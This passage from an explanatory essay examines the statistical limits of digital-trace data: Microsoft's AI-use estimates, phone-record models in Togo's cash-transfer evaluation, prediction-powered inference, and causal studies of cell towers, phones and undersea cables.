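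The mobile factor could make the estimate too high or too low. Imagine 1,000 working-age people, of whom 100 have a computer and another 300 have only a phone. Suppose 30% of the computer owners and 10% of the phone-only group use AI. That is 60 people, or 15% of the 400 people online. If phones generate twice as much web traffic as computers, and the method uses the correct computer access rate of 0.1, it estimates that 3% of the working-age people use AI on computers and 6% on phones. After the overlap correction, the estimate is 88 users, or 22% of people online.

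The method goes wrong because it assumes that people with only a phone are like people with a computer. In a country where few people own computers, those who do are likely to be students, office workers and other well-educated people. But if the phone-only group were as likely to use AI as the computer owners, there would be 120 users, and the method would undercount them. Misra and colleagues concede that their assumptions about phones are difficult to validate.

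### A link with wealth built into the formula

The AI User Share has a rank correlation of 0.83 with GDP per person. Misra and colleagues take this as evidence that AI use is closely linked to a country's economic strength. Part of the correlation arises because computer access is a factor in the formula and people in rich countries own more computers.

Suppose Windows users were equally keen on AI everywhere, with 30% using it in every country, and phones and computers generated equal web traffic. Suppose also that the lowest ratio is 2 devices per 100 people and the 90th percentile is 102. Then the AI User Share would depend only on the number of computers:

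| Devices per 100 working-age people | Computer access in the formula | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 12 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 52 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 102 | 1.00 | 51% |

These values cover most of the range in the 2025 table, from 5% in Cambodia to 59% in the United Arab Emirates. The values would correlate with GDP as strongly as computer ownership does, even though wealth did not affect the share of computer users who chose AI.

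The correlation still holds, since people without a device can't use AI and a measure of the whole population should reflect that. But the correlation can't count as separate evidence that richer people are more interested in AI, or that AI makes countries richer. Microsoft has the data for a more informative test, which would compare GDP with the first factor alone, the share of active Windows users who use AI.

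The formula also affects trends. If AI use among Windows users rose from 30% to 33% everywhere, the AI User Share would go from 6% to 6.5% in the first row of the table and from 51% to 55% in the last. The gap would widen by more than 3 points even though the change among users was the same everywhere. The published figures may show a similar effect. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the gap between North and South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 points, which RYT9 reports as a widening divide, but AI use grew by about 5% of its previous level in both regions.

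Misra and colleagues also noticed that AI use levels off in rich countries, mostly between 25% and 40%, and suggested that there might be a ceiling under current conditions. The formula could cause some of the levelling, since computers beyond the 90th percentile apparently don't raise a country's estimate. By the second quarter of 2026, ten countries were above that range, at more than 43%.

### Is access the main barrier?

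Misra and colleagues conclude from the comparison of people with internet access that the main obstacle to AI use in the 15 countries is lack of access, not low demand. They recommend that governments invest in infrastructure, cheaper connections and digital skills.

This conclusion holds only if people who are now offline would use AI at about the same rate as those already online once they got a connection. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are online and 23% of them use AI, which makes 92 users. If the other 600 got connected and used AI at the same rate, there would be 230 users in total. If only 8% of them used it, there would be 140. The telemetry contains no data on these 600 people, so it can't distinguish between the two outcomes.

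GSMA's figures are a reason to expect the lower one, since most people who don't use mobile internet already live within range of it. Some can't afford a phone or data, which is still a problem of access. Others may lack the skills to use AI, or see no reason to. Misra and colleagues also note that new internet users may differ from early adopters in digital skills and quality of access, which could slow the uptake of AI.

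Microsoft's figures for larger groups of countries also weaken the conclusion. In the first quarter of 2026, it put AI use at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, alongside internet access of 90.1% and 65.7%. Dividing AI use by internet access implies that 31% of people online in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. So the South is behind even among people with internet access, unlike the 15 countries. If the South had as much internet access as the North, and its new internet users were as likely to use AI as its existing ones, its AI User Share would rise to 21.1%, closing a little under half of the gap.

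This calculation has the same weaknesses as Microsoft's estimates, so the exact split isn't reliable. But it gives reason to doubt that connecting people would be enough on its own. Access could still be the largest single barrier in some countries.

### Why Microsoft's measure is still useful

Microsoft's strongest argument for its estimates is that better data often don't exist. Surveys of AI use are scarce outside rich countries, and many international rankings leave out poor countries. Stanford University's ranking of national AI activity covers only 36 countries. The World Bank has estimated AI use from visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user, which excludes people who are offline. That method put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users have a large effect in a small population. Microsoft's AI User Share counts people instead of visits,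 and Microsoft merges small countries into regions.

The measure also detects changes quickly. According to Misra and colleagues, China's AI User Share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's release, which an annual survey would have shown much later. The share probably did rise, since the scaling for phones doesn't affect the trend among Windows users. The size of the rise is less certain, because telemetry from China is limited and many new users may have been on phones.

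As a check, the team compared its results with how often people search Google for "ChatGPT". The team cites unusually high search interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as support for the measure. Pakistan fits well, but in the paper's own table, AI use among people online is only 12% in Sri Lanka and 16% in Peru, both below average. People can also search for a product without using it regularly.

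The European comparison suggests that the estimates can distinguish Norway from Romania and may reveal a sudden change within one country. They are too rough to rank countries a few points apart, so South Korea's rise of four places to 12th deserves less attention than its rise of 15 points in a year.

Microsoft could make the measure more useful by publishing its three factors separately, along with each country's opt-in rate. It could also use the Eurostat results to adjust the formula, as Chi and colleagues used household surveys to train Meta's wealth map. That would probably improve the estimates for Europe, but it wouldn't show whether 0.1 is the right constant for Zambia. Only a survey in Zambia could show that, and it would need to include people with a phone but no computer and people with neither.

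## Can phone records show whether a cash transfer worked?

The estimates so far mostly describe current conditions, such as how poor a village is or how many people use AI. Governments also want to know whether a programme has improved people's lives. They usually find out by interviewing participants and similar people who did not take part. If phone records could replace most of those interviews, an evaluation could cheaply cover every participant who has a phone. Togo's cash programme, Novissi, allowed a good test of this because its rural recipients were randomly chosen to get their money earlier or later.

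### The randomised comparison in Togo

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) covers 49,083 people who had registered for the rural phase and qualified for the cash. The programme randomly assigned 27,673 of them to a treatment group, which received five monthly payments of $15.50 for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 formed a control group, which received the same total from June 2021 without being told beforehand. Because assignment was random, any difference in the groups' welfare before June that is too large to be chance should be an effect of the cash.

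In May 2021 interviewers called 24,294 of the participants and completed 9,511 usable interviews. They asked about food, mental health, money and work, without knowing who had already received cash.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the survey's results from call, text and mobile data records. They trained some models on a survey from September 2020, before the programme, and others on the May 2021 survey. They used each model to predict outcomes for almost all of the 49,083 participants from their phone use during the payment months, then compared the average predictions for the two groups. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

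| Outcome | Survey | Phone records, model trained before the programme | Phone records, model trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | no earlier data | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Access to health care | 0.010 | no earlier data | 0.021 |
| Seven measures combined | 0.061 | no earlier data | 0.015 |

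The survey effects are small. An improvement of 0.072 would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 53rd percentile. The evidence is strong for food security and mental health but weaker for economic status. The government also made a separate payment in the Savanes region, where most recipients lived. Because 63% of the control group registered for that payment, compared with 41% of the treatment group, the survey may understate the benefits of the original transfer.

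An evaluator with only the phone records would have concluded that the cash had no effect on food security. The phone-based estimates for mental health and health care were significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the survey found no clear effect on health care. *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised evaluations, gives slightly higher phone-based figures for these two outcomes (0.030 and 0.031) but also describes the phone estimates as unreliable.

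The model trained before the programme estimated that the cash had lowered consumption by 0.7 cents a day. This tiny difference was highly statistically significant because the comparison included nearly 49,000 people, but the survey showed no such fall.

A study in Haiti had a similar result with larger payments. After a drought, the World Food Programme paid households about $50 a month for three months in 2016. It scored households for vulnerability and paid those above a local cut-off, so researchers could compare households on either side. In *Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction*, Barriga-Cabanillas, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) found that the cash significantly raised household spending as measured by surveys, but not as predicted from phone records. Blumenstock worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but they cover different countries,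 operators and programmes.

### Why a model can rank people but miss a change

The Togolese phone models predicted long-term poverty much better than they predicted the outcomes that the cash improved. In the survey before the programme, they explained 14% of the variance in the proxy means test but only 0.2% in food security. In the later survey, they explained 5% for the proxy means test, 0.8% for food security and 0.2% for mental health. The people in that survey were also harder to tell apart, because the programme had selected them for being poor.

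Weak predictions make a real effect look smaller. If predicted and measured food security have a correlation of r, a person whose measured score is one standard deviation higher has a predicted score only r standard deviations higher, on average. This applies when the predictions have the same spread as the outcome, as the published standard errors suggest they did. If cash alters phone use in the same way as ordinary differences in food security do, then:

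phone-based effect = r × true effect

For food security, the correlation r was √0.008, or about 0.09, so a true effect of 0.064 would appear as 0.006. The estimate's standard error (the typical size of its random error) was 0.013, so the comparison had almost no chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required a correlation of nearly 0.6, about what phone models achieved when predicting household possessions across Togo. Aiken and colleagues found food security and mental health very hard to predict throughout their four-country work, so a different country probably wouldn't have helped much.

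By the same formula, the mental health effect should have appeared as about 0.003, far below the 0.028 in the table. The higher figure could be due to chance, or the cash may have changed phone use in ways unrelated to mental health, so the result is weak evidence that the phone model partly worked.

The effect of larger payments would be easier to detect, but perhaps still too small. Aiken and colleagues cite a Kenyan programme whose much larger transfers raised food security by 0.26 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.09, that effect would appear as 0.023, which is less than twice the standard error.

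Even when a model's predictions correlate strongly with people's wealth, they can miss the effect of a cash transfer, because the model was trained on differences between people rather than changes in one person's life. Smartphone owners may be much richer than people with basic phones, but a family that receives $15 a month may buy food and keep its basic phone, so its predicted wealth stays the same.

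Much of the phone model's ability to rank poor Togolese came from location, which poses a similar problem. Variance in the proxy means test was 8 to 15 times as large between cantons as within them, but for the other measures it was only about 1 to 2 times as large. A person's canton is therefore a poor predictor of their food security. Location also can't be used to detect the effect of the cash, because the programme assigned individuals at random and the treatment and control groups lived in the same places.

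The cash changed how people used their phones, but only slightly. Recipients used their phones on more days (an increase of 0.064 standard deviations) and had more contacts (0.033 standard deviations). A model trained to identify recipients from these records ranked a random recipient above a random non-recipient 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using changes in each person's phone use as features didn't improve the predictions of welfare, nor did using only data from the two weeks after the first payment.

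Phone habits also change for other reasons. A curfew in Savanes in early 2021 reduced the average number of towers people called through. If a model associates travel with wealth, the curfew would make everyone there look poorer. This wouldn't bias a randomised comparison much, because both groups lived under the curfew, but it could badly bias a comparison of recipients before and after the programme.

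*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users in Haiti to test whether a model based on phone records stayed accurate over time. The correlation between the model's predictions and wealth fell from 0.44 in 2018 to 0.37 in 2021. The researchers suggest that the pandemic and apps such as WhatsApp, which are missing from call records, changed the link between phone use and wealth. But a new model trained on the 2021 survey reached a correlation of only 0.32, so phone records may have become less informative. The old model also had an advantage, because its training data included earlier answers from the same people.

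Aiken and colleagues doubt that noisy survey answers explain the failure in Togo, because the survey was precise enough to detect effects. But an average over thousands of people can reveal a small effect even when each person's answers are too noisy to predict, so the survey's precision doesn't rule out noise as a cause. Their other explanations, that the people studied were very similar to one another and that the outcomes leave little trace in phone records, seem stronger.

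Improvements such as a better diet are hard to detect in call records. Other digital data may work better when they show what people buy with the money. A study of one-off $1,000 transfers in rural Kenya estimated housing quality from satellite images, in which new roofs are visible. Its results were similar to those from a survey, though noisier.

### When a programme alters the records

Phone records can also suggest an improvement that never happened. Suppose that in a training survey, each extra dollar of monthly airtime is associated with a wealth score 0.1 standard deviations higher. If a programme then gives poor people $3 of airtime a month and they use it all, a model trained on this survey will estimate that their wealth has risen by 0.3 standard deviations, even if they own nothing more than before.

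Haitian data suggest that this could easily happen. The total and average size of customers' airtime purchases were among the features the 2018 wealth model used most, and the average purchase was nearly three times as large in the richest third as in the poorest. When a Haitian operator began lending airtime to new customers, weekly phone spending more than doubled among the third who had spent least. A wealth model could have scored these customers as considerably richer, even though the loans were only a few cents and had not doubled their wealth.

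This problem was extreme in Togo because Novissi paid people by mobile money. When the researchers included mobile money records, their model distinguished recipients from non-recipients with 99.8% accuracy on the same ranking test. If such a model also associated large mobile money receipts with wealth, the payment itself would count as evidence that the programme worked. The researchers left these features out of their main analysis, but removing features only helps when researchers know which ones the programme has altered.

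Handing out phones can make recipients look poorer because it brings poorer people into the data, as happens when a platform grows. If phone owners average 50 on a wealth score and the whole population averages 38, giving everyone in the treatment group a phone would make that group appear 12 points poorer than the control group, even if the model were perfectly accurate and the phones had no effect on wealth.

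### Correcting the predictions with interviews

The remedy is to interview a random sample of each group after the programme and measure how wrong the predictions are. If the error is the measured outcome minus the predicted one, then:

corrected effect = predicted effect + (average error in treatment group − average error in control group)

For example, the average prediction might be 0.1 higher in the treatment group than in the control group. If interviews show that predictions are 0.3 too low on average in the treatment group and correct on average in the control group, the corrected effect is 0.1 + (0.3 − 0) = 0.4. In the airtime example, predictions are 0.3 too high for recipients, so the corrected effect is 0.3 + (−0.3 − 0) = 0.

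This works because a random sample should have about the same average prediction as its whole group. Adding the group's average prediction and subtracting the sample's therefore leaves the average measured outcome, apart from chance. Even a badly biased model doesn't bias the result. An error that is equal in both groups doesn't need correcting, since it cancels when the evaluator compares them.

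*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach into a general method for calculating confidence intervals. The method was tested on several real tasks, and in every one, an interval that treated predictions as measurements missed the true value.

But poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the interviews alone. If predictions have the same spread as the outcome and a correlation of 0.09 with it, their errors have a standard deviation √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.09) = 1.35 times that of the outcome. The standard error would be at least 35% larger than without the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a weight, λ:

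group average = λ × average prediction among people not interviewed + average of (measured outcome − λ × prediction) among people interviewed

The formula uses only the interviews when λ is 0 and makes full use of the predictions when λ is 1. The method chooses λ from the data, so useless predictions get a weight near 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the choice mainly affects its precision.

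Good predictions can reduce the number of interviews an evaluation needs. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the reduction roughly equals the share of variance the predictions explain. A model that explained half of the variance would roughly halve the number of interviews. In Togo, where the models explained 0.8% of the variance in food security, they would have reduced the number of interviews by about 76 out of 9,511.

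*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Togo study, reports that combining predictions with outcomes from the later survey gave effects similar to those from the survey alone. Because the predictions were so weak, nearly all of the information probably came from the survey. The result supports correcting the predictions with survey data, but it doesn't show that phone records could replace interviews.

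The need for new interviews is also a practical obstacle. Pettersson and colleagues want a single wealth map to serve many evaluations, and object that prediction-powered inference requires new measurements for each one. Their own correction for shrinkage needs no new survey, but without measurements taken after a programme, it cannot detect whether free airtime or phones have changed the link between the features and wealth.

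### When the correction fails

The interviews have to cover both groups and take place after the programme has begun, because a survey from before Novissi could not have revealed errors that the payments caused. The errors also have to be estimated separately for each group. In the example above, with equal numbers of interviews in each group, the average error would be 0.15, and adding it to both groups would leave the estimated effect at 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.4.

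Researchers also have to avoid using the same interviews to train the model and to correct it. A model's errors are smaller on the interviews it was trained on than on new ones, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using those errors for the correction makes confidence intervals too narrow. One solution is to split the interviews into several parts, train a model on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat this for each part.

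Nonresponse is harder to fix. Interviewers in Togo got usable answers from only 39% of the numbers they called. The response rate was similar in both groups, and the researchers weighted the answers using phone records and registration data. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) extends this kind of correction to cases where data available for everyone can account for whose outcomes were measured. But researchers can't tell from phone records whether hungry people are less likely to answer than others with the same phone use.

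The survey sometimes reaches the wrong person. Men answered 40% of the phones registered with women's voter cards. If a husband describes his own mental health, neither the survey nor a correction based on it shows whether the cash helped his wife.

The most serious failure occurs when the survey covers only phone users but the programme is also meant for people without phones. Suppose 60% of eligible people have phones and the cash raises their welfare by 0.4 standard deviations. The other 40% are poorer and gain 0.7. The true average effect is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52, but the corrected estimate will be 0.4, however many phone users the researchers interview. The estimate would instead be too high if people without phones gained less than phone users, perhaps because they had to pay someone to collect their cash.

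This didn't bias the estimate for Novissi's recipients, since everyone needed a SIM card to register. But the evaluation can't show how cash would affect poor Togolese without one. The gap was much larger in Haiti, where researchers could match only 23% of the 58,881 households the World Food Programme scored for its programme to the partner operator's records. The households without phones were the most vulnerable on average.

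To estimate the effect on everyone, researchers would have to sample from a list of all eligible people and visit those they can't call. They could use corrected predictions for people who had phones before the programme and interviews alone for the rest, then average the two effects, weighted by each group's share of the eligible population. Most of the interviewing budget might then have to go to people without phones, because the records can't reduce the number of interviews needed for that group.

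## Why a link between connectivity and wealth does not show a cause

The phone models that Aiken and colleagues tested in Togo could rank people by wealth but did not detect the effect of a cash transfer on them. It is also a mistake to assume that whatever predicts wealth creates it. On Meta's wealth map, places with more cell towers and phones tend to be richer, but this does not show that new towers would enrich a poor district. The map would look much the same if towers had no effect on incomes. Chi and colleagues, who built the map, warn that "no deeper inference or causal interpretation should be drawn" from this link. Towers may well raise incomes, and an experiment in the Philippines suggests that they can.

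### Other explanations for the pattern

Richer people buy more devices. A family that can afford three phones adds three to the count for its map cell, so here wealth causes connectivity.

Operators also build where they expect customers to pay. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Mobile Network Adoption* describes thousands of isolated places in the Philippines that phone companies don't find commercially viable. *Mobile Internet Connectivity and Household Wealth in the Philippines* (Wei, Lee and Iddawela, 2025) adds that wealthier communities may have more power to lobby for public investment in the internet.

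Cities and electricity can raise both wealth and connectivity. A town on the power grid can support workshops and cold storage, and its residents can charge their phones. It will be richer and better connected than a village off the grid, even if phones contribute nothing to its income.

Finally, Meta has better data on connected places, since its tower counts depend on where its users are. Suppose every village has one tower, but only the richer villages have Facebook users. Meta would count one tower in each richer village and none in the poorer ones, so wealth would correlate with Meta's tower counts even though every village has the same number of towers.

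Analysts can reduce some of these problems by comparing similar places, such as villages that all have electricity. But they can't adjust for things they haven't measured, like an operator's private forecast of which towns are about to grow. If the operator builds in those towns first, the towers will come before the growth without having caused it.

### What feature importance measures

Connectivity features rank among the most important in Meta's model of wealth. Chi and colleagues measured importance in two ways. One is the share of the variance in wealth that a feature explains on its own. The other is the feature's gain, which is roughly how much the model's error falls, on average, each time a tree uses that feature to split villages into groups. Both measure how much a feature helps to predict wealth under existing conditions, so a high rank does not show that changing connectivity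 would change wealth.

Suppose half of a country's villages each have electricity, 100 phones and a wealth score of 10, while the other half each have no electricity, 20 phones and a score of 0. A model can then predict a village's wealth perfectly from its number of phones. If a charity gives 80 phones to a village without electricity, the model's prediction for that village rises from 0 to 10, even though the residents have gained only the phones. Electricity adds nothing to the predictions once the model has the phone count, so the model could give electricity an importance of zero even if it were the only cause of the difference in wealth.

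A feature's importance also depends on how analysts divide information among features. Chi and colleagues note that no single satellite feature is especially predictive, although all 100 together make the model more accurate. Connectivity may rank higher partly because its information is spread across only five features.

### How selection can create a link

A platform can create a correlation just by recording some people and not others. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half are rich and half are urban, with no relationship between the two. One platform records anyone who is rich or urban. Another, whose app needs both an expensive phone and a fast city network, records 60% of people who are both rich and urban and 10% of everyone else.

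| | Whole population | Platform that records anyone rich or urban | Platform that favours people who are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, urban | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| Rich, rural | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Not rich, urban | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Not rich, rural | 250 | 0 | 25 |
| Urban share of rich people | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| Urban share of non-rich people | 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the first platform's data, half of the rich people are urban, but all of the non-rich people are. The platform records only people who are rich or urban, so anyone in its data who isn't rich must be urban. This selection produces a correlation of −0.5 between being rich and being urban, an example of collider bias. An analyst might conclude from it that city life makes people poor, and from the second platform's data that city life makes people rich.

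The first platform covers 75% of the population, so collider bias can occur even when most people are in the data. The bias disappears only if living in a city multiplies a person's chance of being in the data by the same factor whether or not they are rich. An analyst can't check this without information about the people who are missing.

Meta's map is at less risk of this problem because its labels come from surveys. The risk is greater in studies that compare a platform's users with one another, for example to find out whether a phone company's city customers are richer than its rural ones.

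### Testing internet access with a map that counts it

Just as a phone model could mistake free airtime for wealth, a wealth map can mislead researchers when a programme changes the model's inputs. Suppose a government brings the internet to 500 villages and wants to know whether this made them richer. It has no new survey, so a researcher updates the features and runs a wealth model like Meta's again. In simplified form, the model might be:

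predicted wealth = 0.4 × connectivity + 0.6 × other features

If the programme raises connectivity by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, the model's wealth prediction rises by 0.4. The researcher reports a large benefit, though nobody has become richer. The study is circular because its result is just the model's weight on connectivity multiplied by the increase in connectivity.

The usual safeguards don't solve this problem. Adding more villages would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Choosing at random which villages get the programme would show that it raised predicted wealth, but not that it raised actual wealth. Comparing connected and unconnected villages on the existing map is circular, because the connected ones score higher partly for being connected.

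Rebuilding the map without the connectivity features would remove the most direct error, but Chi and colleagues found that leaving out key predictors substantially reduces the map's accuracy. A better option would be to measure wealth after the programme, by surveying all the villages or by interviewing a random sample in each group to correct the predictions.

Even survey data can be slightly circular, because the DHS wealth score counts a telephone as a sign of wealth. A family that buys its first phone because of a new tower will score higher even if it cuts back on food to pay for it. Researchers can avoid this by recalculating the score without the telephone question. The link between GDP and Microsoft's estimates of AI use is partly circular in a similar way.

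### Random assignment of towers and phones

To measure the effect of connectivity, researchers need some people to be better connected than others for reasons unrelated to their wealth. The surest way to arrange this is a lottery, which Joshua Blumenstock, Niall Keleher, Arman Rezaee and Erin Troland used to decide which isolated communities in the Philippines would get a new cell tower. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Getting Connected* describes a trial with 14 sites and 2,500 households, in which the programme also provided free SIM cards.

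The towers raised household incomes by 17% and improved food security by 13%, according to *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* (Hjort and Tian, 2025), a review of 153 studies. The gains came from self-employment in the villages and jobs outside them. Because researchers chose the sites at random, an operator's preference for places with better economic prospects can't explain the gains.

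Chance could still explain the result, because there were only 14 sites. Households in one village share weather, harvests and prices, so they provide less information than the same number of independent households. If 5% of the variation in income were between sites, 2,500 households would be about as informative as 250 independent ones. The 17% figure is therefore less certain than it would be if all 2,500 households were independent.

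Studies should also compare all households at sites with and without towers, rather than users with non-users. *Connecting Isolated Communities* (Keleher, Barela and colleagues, 2020) found that farming households were 10 percentage points more likely than others to adopt the network, and households headed by women were 5 points more likely to use it at least once. If farmers earn less than their neighbours, users could look poorer than non-users even where the tower had raised everyone's income.

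The trial measured the effect of a first tower in places that phone companies had chosen not to serve, so it gives no reason to expect that another tower in Manila would raise incomes by 17%.

Roessler, Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of phones themselves in Tanzania (*The economic impact of mobile phone ownership*). They randomly assigned women to receive a smartphone, a basic phone or cash, or to be in a control group. Over 13 months, smartphones raised annual consumption per person in the women's households by 20%. Hjort and Tian put this at three times the effect of basic phones and 3.6 times the effect of cash, which implies gains of about 7% from basic phones and 6% from cash.

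The cash group is useful because a smartphone is also a valuable gift. If the women given phones had benefited only from the phone's resale value, they should have done about as well as women given a similar amount of cash. Their much larger gain suggests that using the phone mattered, provided the cash grant was not worth much less than the phone.

By the end of the trial, only 34% of the women given smartphones still had them. Comparing these women with the rest would be a poor way to estimate the benefit of keeping a phone, because some of the others may have sold theirs to pay for a family emergency. The women who kept their phones would then look better off for reasons unrelated to the phone. The 20% figure avoids this problem because it includes everyone who was given a smartphone, but it measures the effect of handing out smartphones, not of owning one all year. Roessler and colleagues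 believe the loss of handsets reduced the benefits.

Cheaper data seems to have had less effect. Hjort and Tian describe a trial in which a Kenyan phone company gave free data to randomly chosen poor customers who owned a suitable phone but had not used data in the past year. Data use rose moderately, but there was no significant change in employment or consumption. These customers already had coverage and a phone, and they may have had little use for the internet.

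"Connectivity" is too broad a term for a causal claim, because a first tower, a smartphone and free data are different interventions with different effects. A government can't tell from a correlation between connectivity and wealth which one to pay for. Training may matter too. In Malawi, *Closing the Mobile Gender Gap* (Roessler, Bhattacharya and colleagues) found that smartphones with individual training improved women's digital skills and use of mobile money more than cash or a version of the programme for couples.

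### Undersea cables in Africa

Researchers cannot randomly assign a national internet backbone, so they look for events that approximate random assignment. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) used the arrival of undersea cables on the African coast. They compared the change in employment near the fibre-optic lines on land, where the faster internet should have arrived, with the change farther away.

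Suppose employment rises from 60% to 66% near the lines and from 58% to 61% farther away. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the two areas and any national boom that affects both equally. It requires that employment would have changed by the same amount in both areas without the cables.

In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen estimated that fast internet raised employment by 4.6 percentage points in the DHS data, 7.7 in the multi-country Afrobarometer survey, and 2.2 in South Africa's labour force survey. But Roodman (2024), in a comment with the same title, found that most of their results depended on how they had defined a connected place.

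The study treated people within about 560 metres of a fibre line as connected and compared them with people up to 11 km away. But most Africans don't get broadband from a cable to their home. In 2012 the continent had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones. The DHS also shifts its survey locations, so they can't reliably show who lives within 560 metres of a line. In the study's Afrobarometer data, the places treated as connected were less likely to have 3G coverage in 2014 than the comparison places.

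Roodman first corrected the data and some of the locations, which lowered the estimated average effect on employment across the three surveys from 3.6 points to 2.6. He then tried wider zones that matched 3G coverage much better, and the estimate fell to 0.4 or 0.5 points. With a standard error of 0.7, the true effect could plausibly be between about −1 and 2 points, so a modest gain in employment is still possible.

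Most of the remaining gain came from the DHS, whose surveys before and after the cables were almost nine years apart on average, long enough for other trends to affect the result. Fibre lines tend to follow main roads, and places on main roads may have grown faster anyway. The study also found that places near the lines became brighter at night, but Roodman attributes this mainly to a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010.

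Roodman's criticism of the zones seems convincing, because he checked his alternatives against measured coverage. He revised the comment in September 2025 and reached the same conclusion. Hjort and Tian's review cites the original results without mentioning the criticism. The review also draws on many other studies to conclude that the internet has had sizeable economic effects in many developing countries, but several of those studies use similar cable designs and could have similar weaknesses.

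### Distance to a cable as a substitute for a lottery

Wei and colleagues used undersea cables differently, to study mobile internet and household wealth in the Philippines. Building a network is cheaper close to the points where cables come ashore, so communities there tend to have more cell towers. If being near a landing point affects wealth only through the towers, it can serve as an instrument, a source of variation in connectivity that works somewhat like a lottery. In simplified form:

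effect per tower = difference in wealth between near and far places ÷ difference in number of towers

For example, communities near landing points might have one more tower than distant communities, and their wealth scores might be 0.05 higher, which gives an estimated effect of 0.05 per tower. But if the communities near landing points also have better ports, and the ports account for 0.03 of the gap, the true effect is 0.02 per tower.

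Wei and colleagues estimate that doubling the density of towers raises household wealth by 0.04 standard deviations, about ten times the estimate from an ordinary regression. This is surprising because an ordinary regression should overestimate the effect of towers if operators prefer rich places. Errors in the tower counts could have weakened the ordinary estimate, or towers may do more good in the places where distance affects whether operators build them. Landing points may also be linked to wealth in some other way.

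The researchers tested this last possibility with survey data from 2003, when some cables had landed but there were no mobile internet towers yet. Distance to a landing point had no significant link with wealth then. This supports their method, but it can't rule out other advantages that developed near the landing points later. They also caution that the estimate applies to rural areas and smaller towns and cities, because operators may prioritize the largest cities wherever the cables land.

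Even if the estimate is right, eight times as many towers (three doublings) would raise wealth by only 0.12 standard deviations. Tower counts can help distinguish a rich city from a poor village even if the towers cause at most a small part of the difference in wealth.

### High coverage and American friendships

Better coverage would not establish cause. In *Social capital I* and *Social capital II*, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2022) analysed 21 billion Facebook friendships in the United States. Their sample included about 84% of Americans aged 25 to 44, far better coverage than most platform data offer.

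"Social capital I: measurement and associations with economic mobility" found that children from poor families earn more as adults if they grow up in counties where poorer people have more rich friends. The correlation across counties was about 0.65. The paper calculates that poor children's adult incomes would be 20% higher if they grew up in counties with as many of these friendships as the average rich child's county has.

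Counties where rich and poor people are friends may also have better schools or more stable families, so a programme that encourages such friendships might not produce this result. Adding the missing 16% of people to the friendship data wouldn't show which of these differences raised the children's incomes.

The second paper has stronger causal evidence, but on a narrower question. The share of richer students in a high school varies somewhat from one year group to the next. Poorer students made more rich friends in year groups where that share was higher, at least in schools where richer and poorer students mixed readily. This suggests that the mix of students affects who becomes friends, but not that the friendships raise incomes.

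### What each kind of claim requires

A feature doesn't have to cause wealth to predict it. Phone counts can help an aid agency find poor villages even if phones have no effect on income, as long as phone counts and wealth are also linked in the places and years where the agency uses the model. The agency should test the model on places it wasn't trained on and check it again when the platform or its users change. It should be especially careful if people can change the feature directly, for instance by handing out phones.

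A claim that describes a whole population requires information about non-users. Either nearly everyone must be in the data, the missing people must resemble the recorded ones, or the analyst must have surveys or a census that can correct for the difference. One of these conditions must hold for each group the claim covers.

Anyone who claims that connectivity made people richer should be able to name the intervention, such as a first tower or a free smartphone, and explain how they know what would have happened without it. The best way to know is to assign the intervention by lottery. Without a lottery, they need to show convincingly that some places got connected and others didn't for reasons unrelated to the places' wealth or prospects. They should also measure wealth in a way that doesn't count the new connection itself, and include people without devices if the claim covers them. The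 Philippine tower trial meets most of these conditions, although it had only 14 sites. Meta's map of 135 countries can't show what effect a tower has in any of them.
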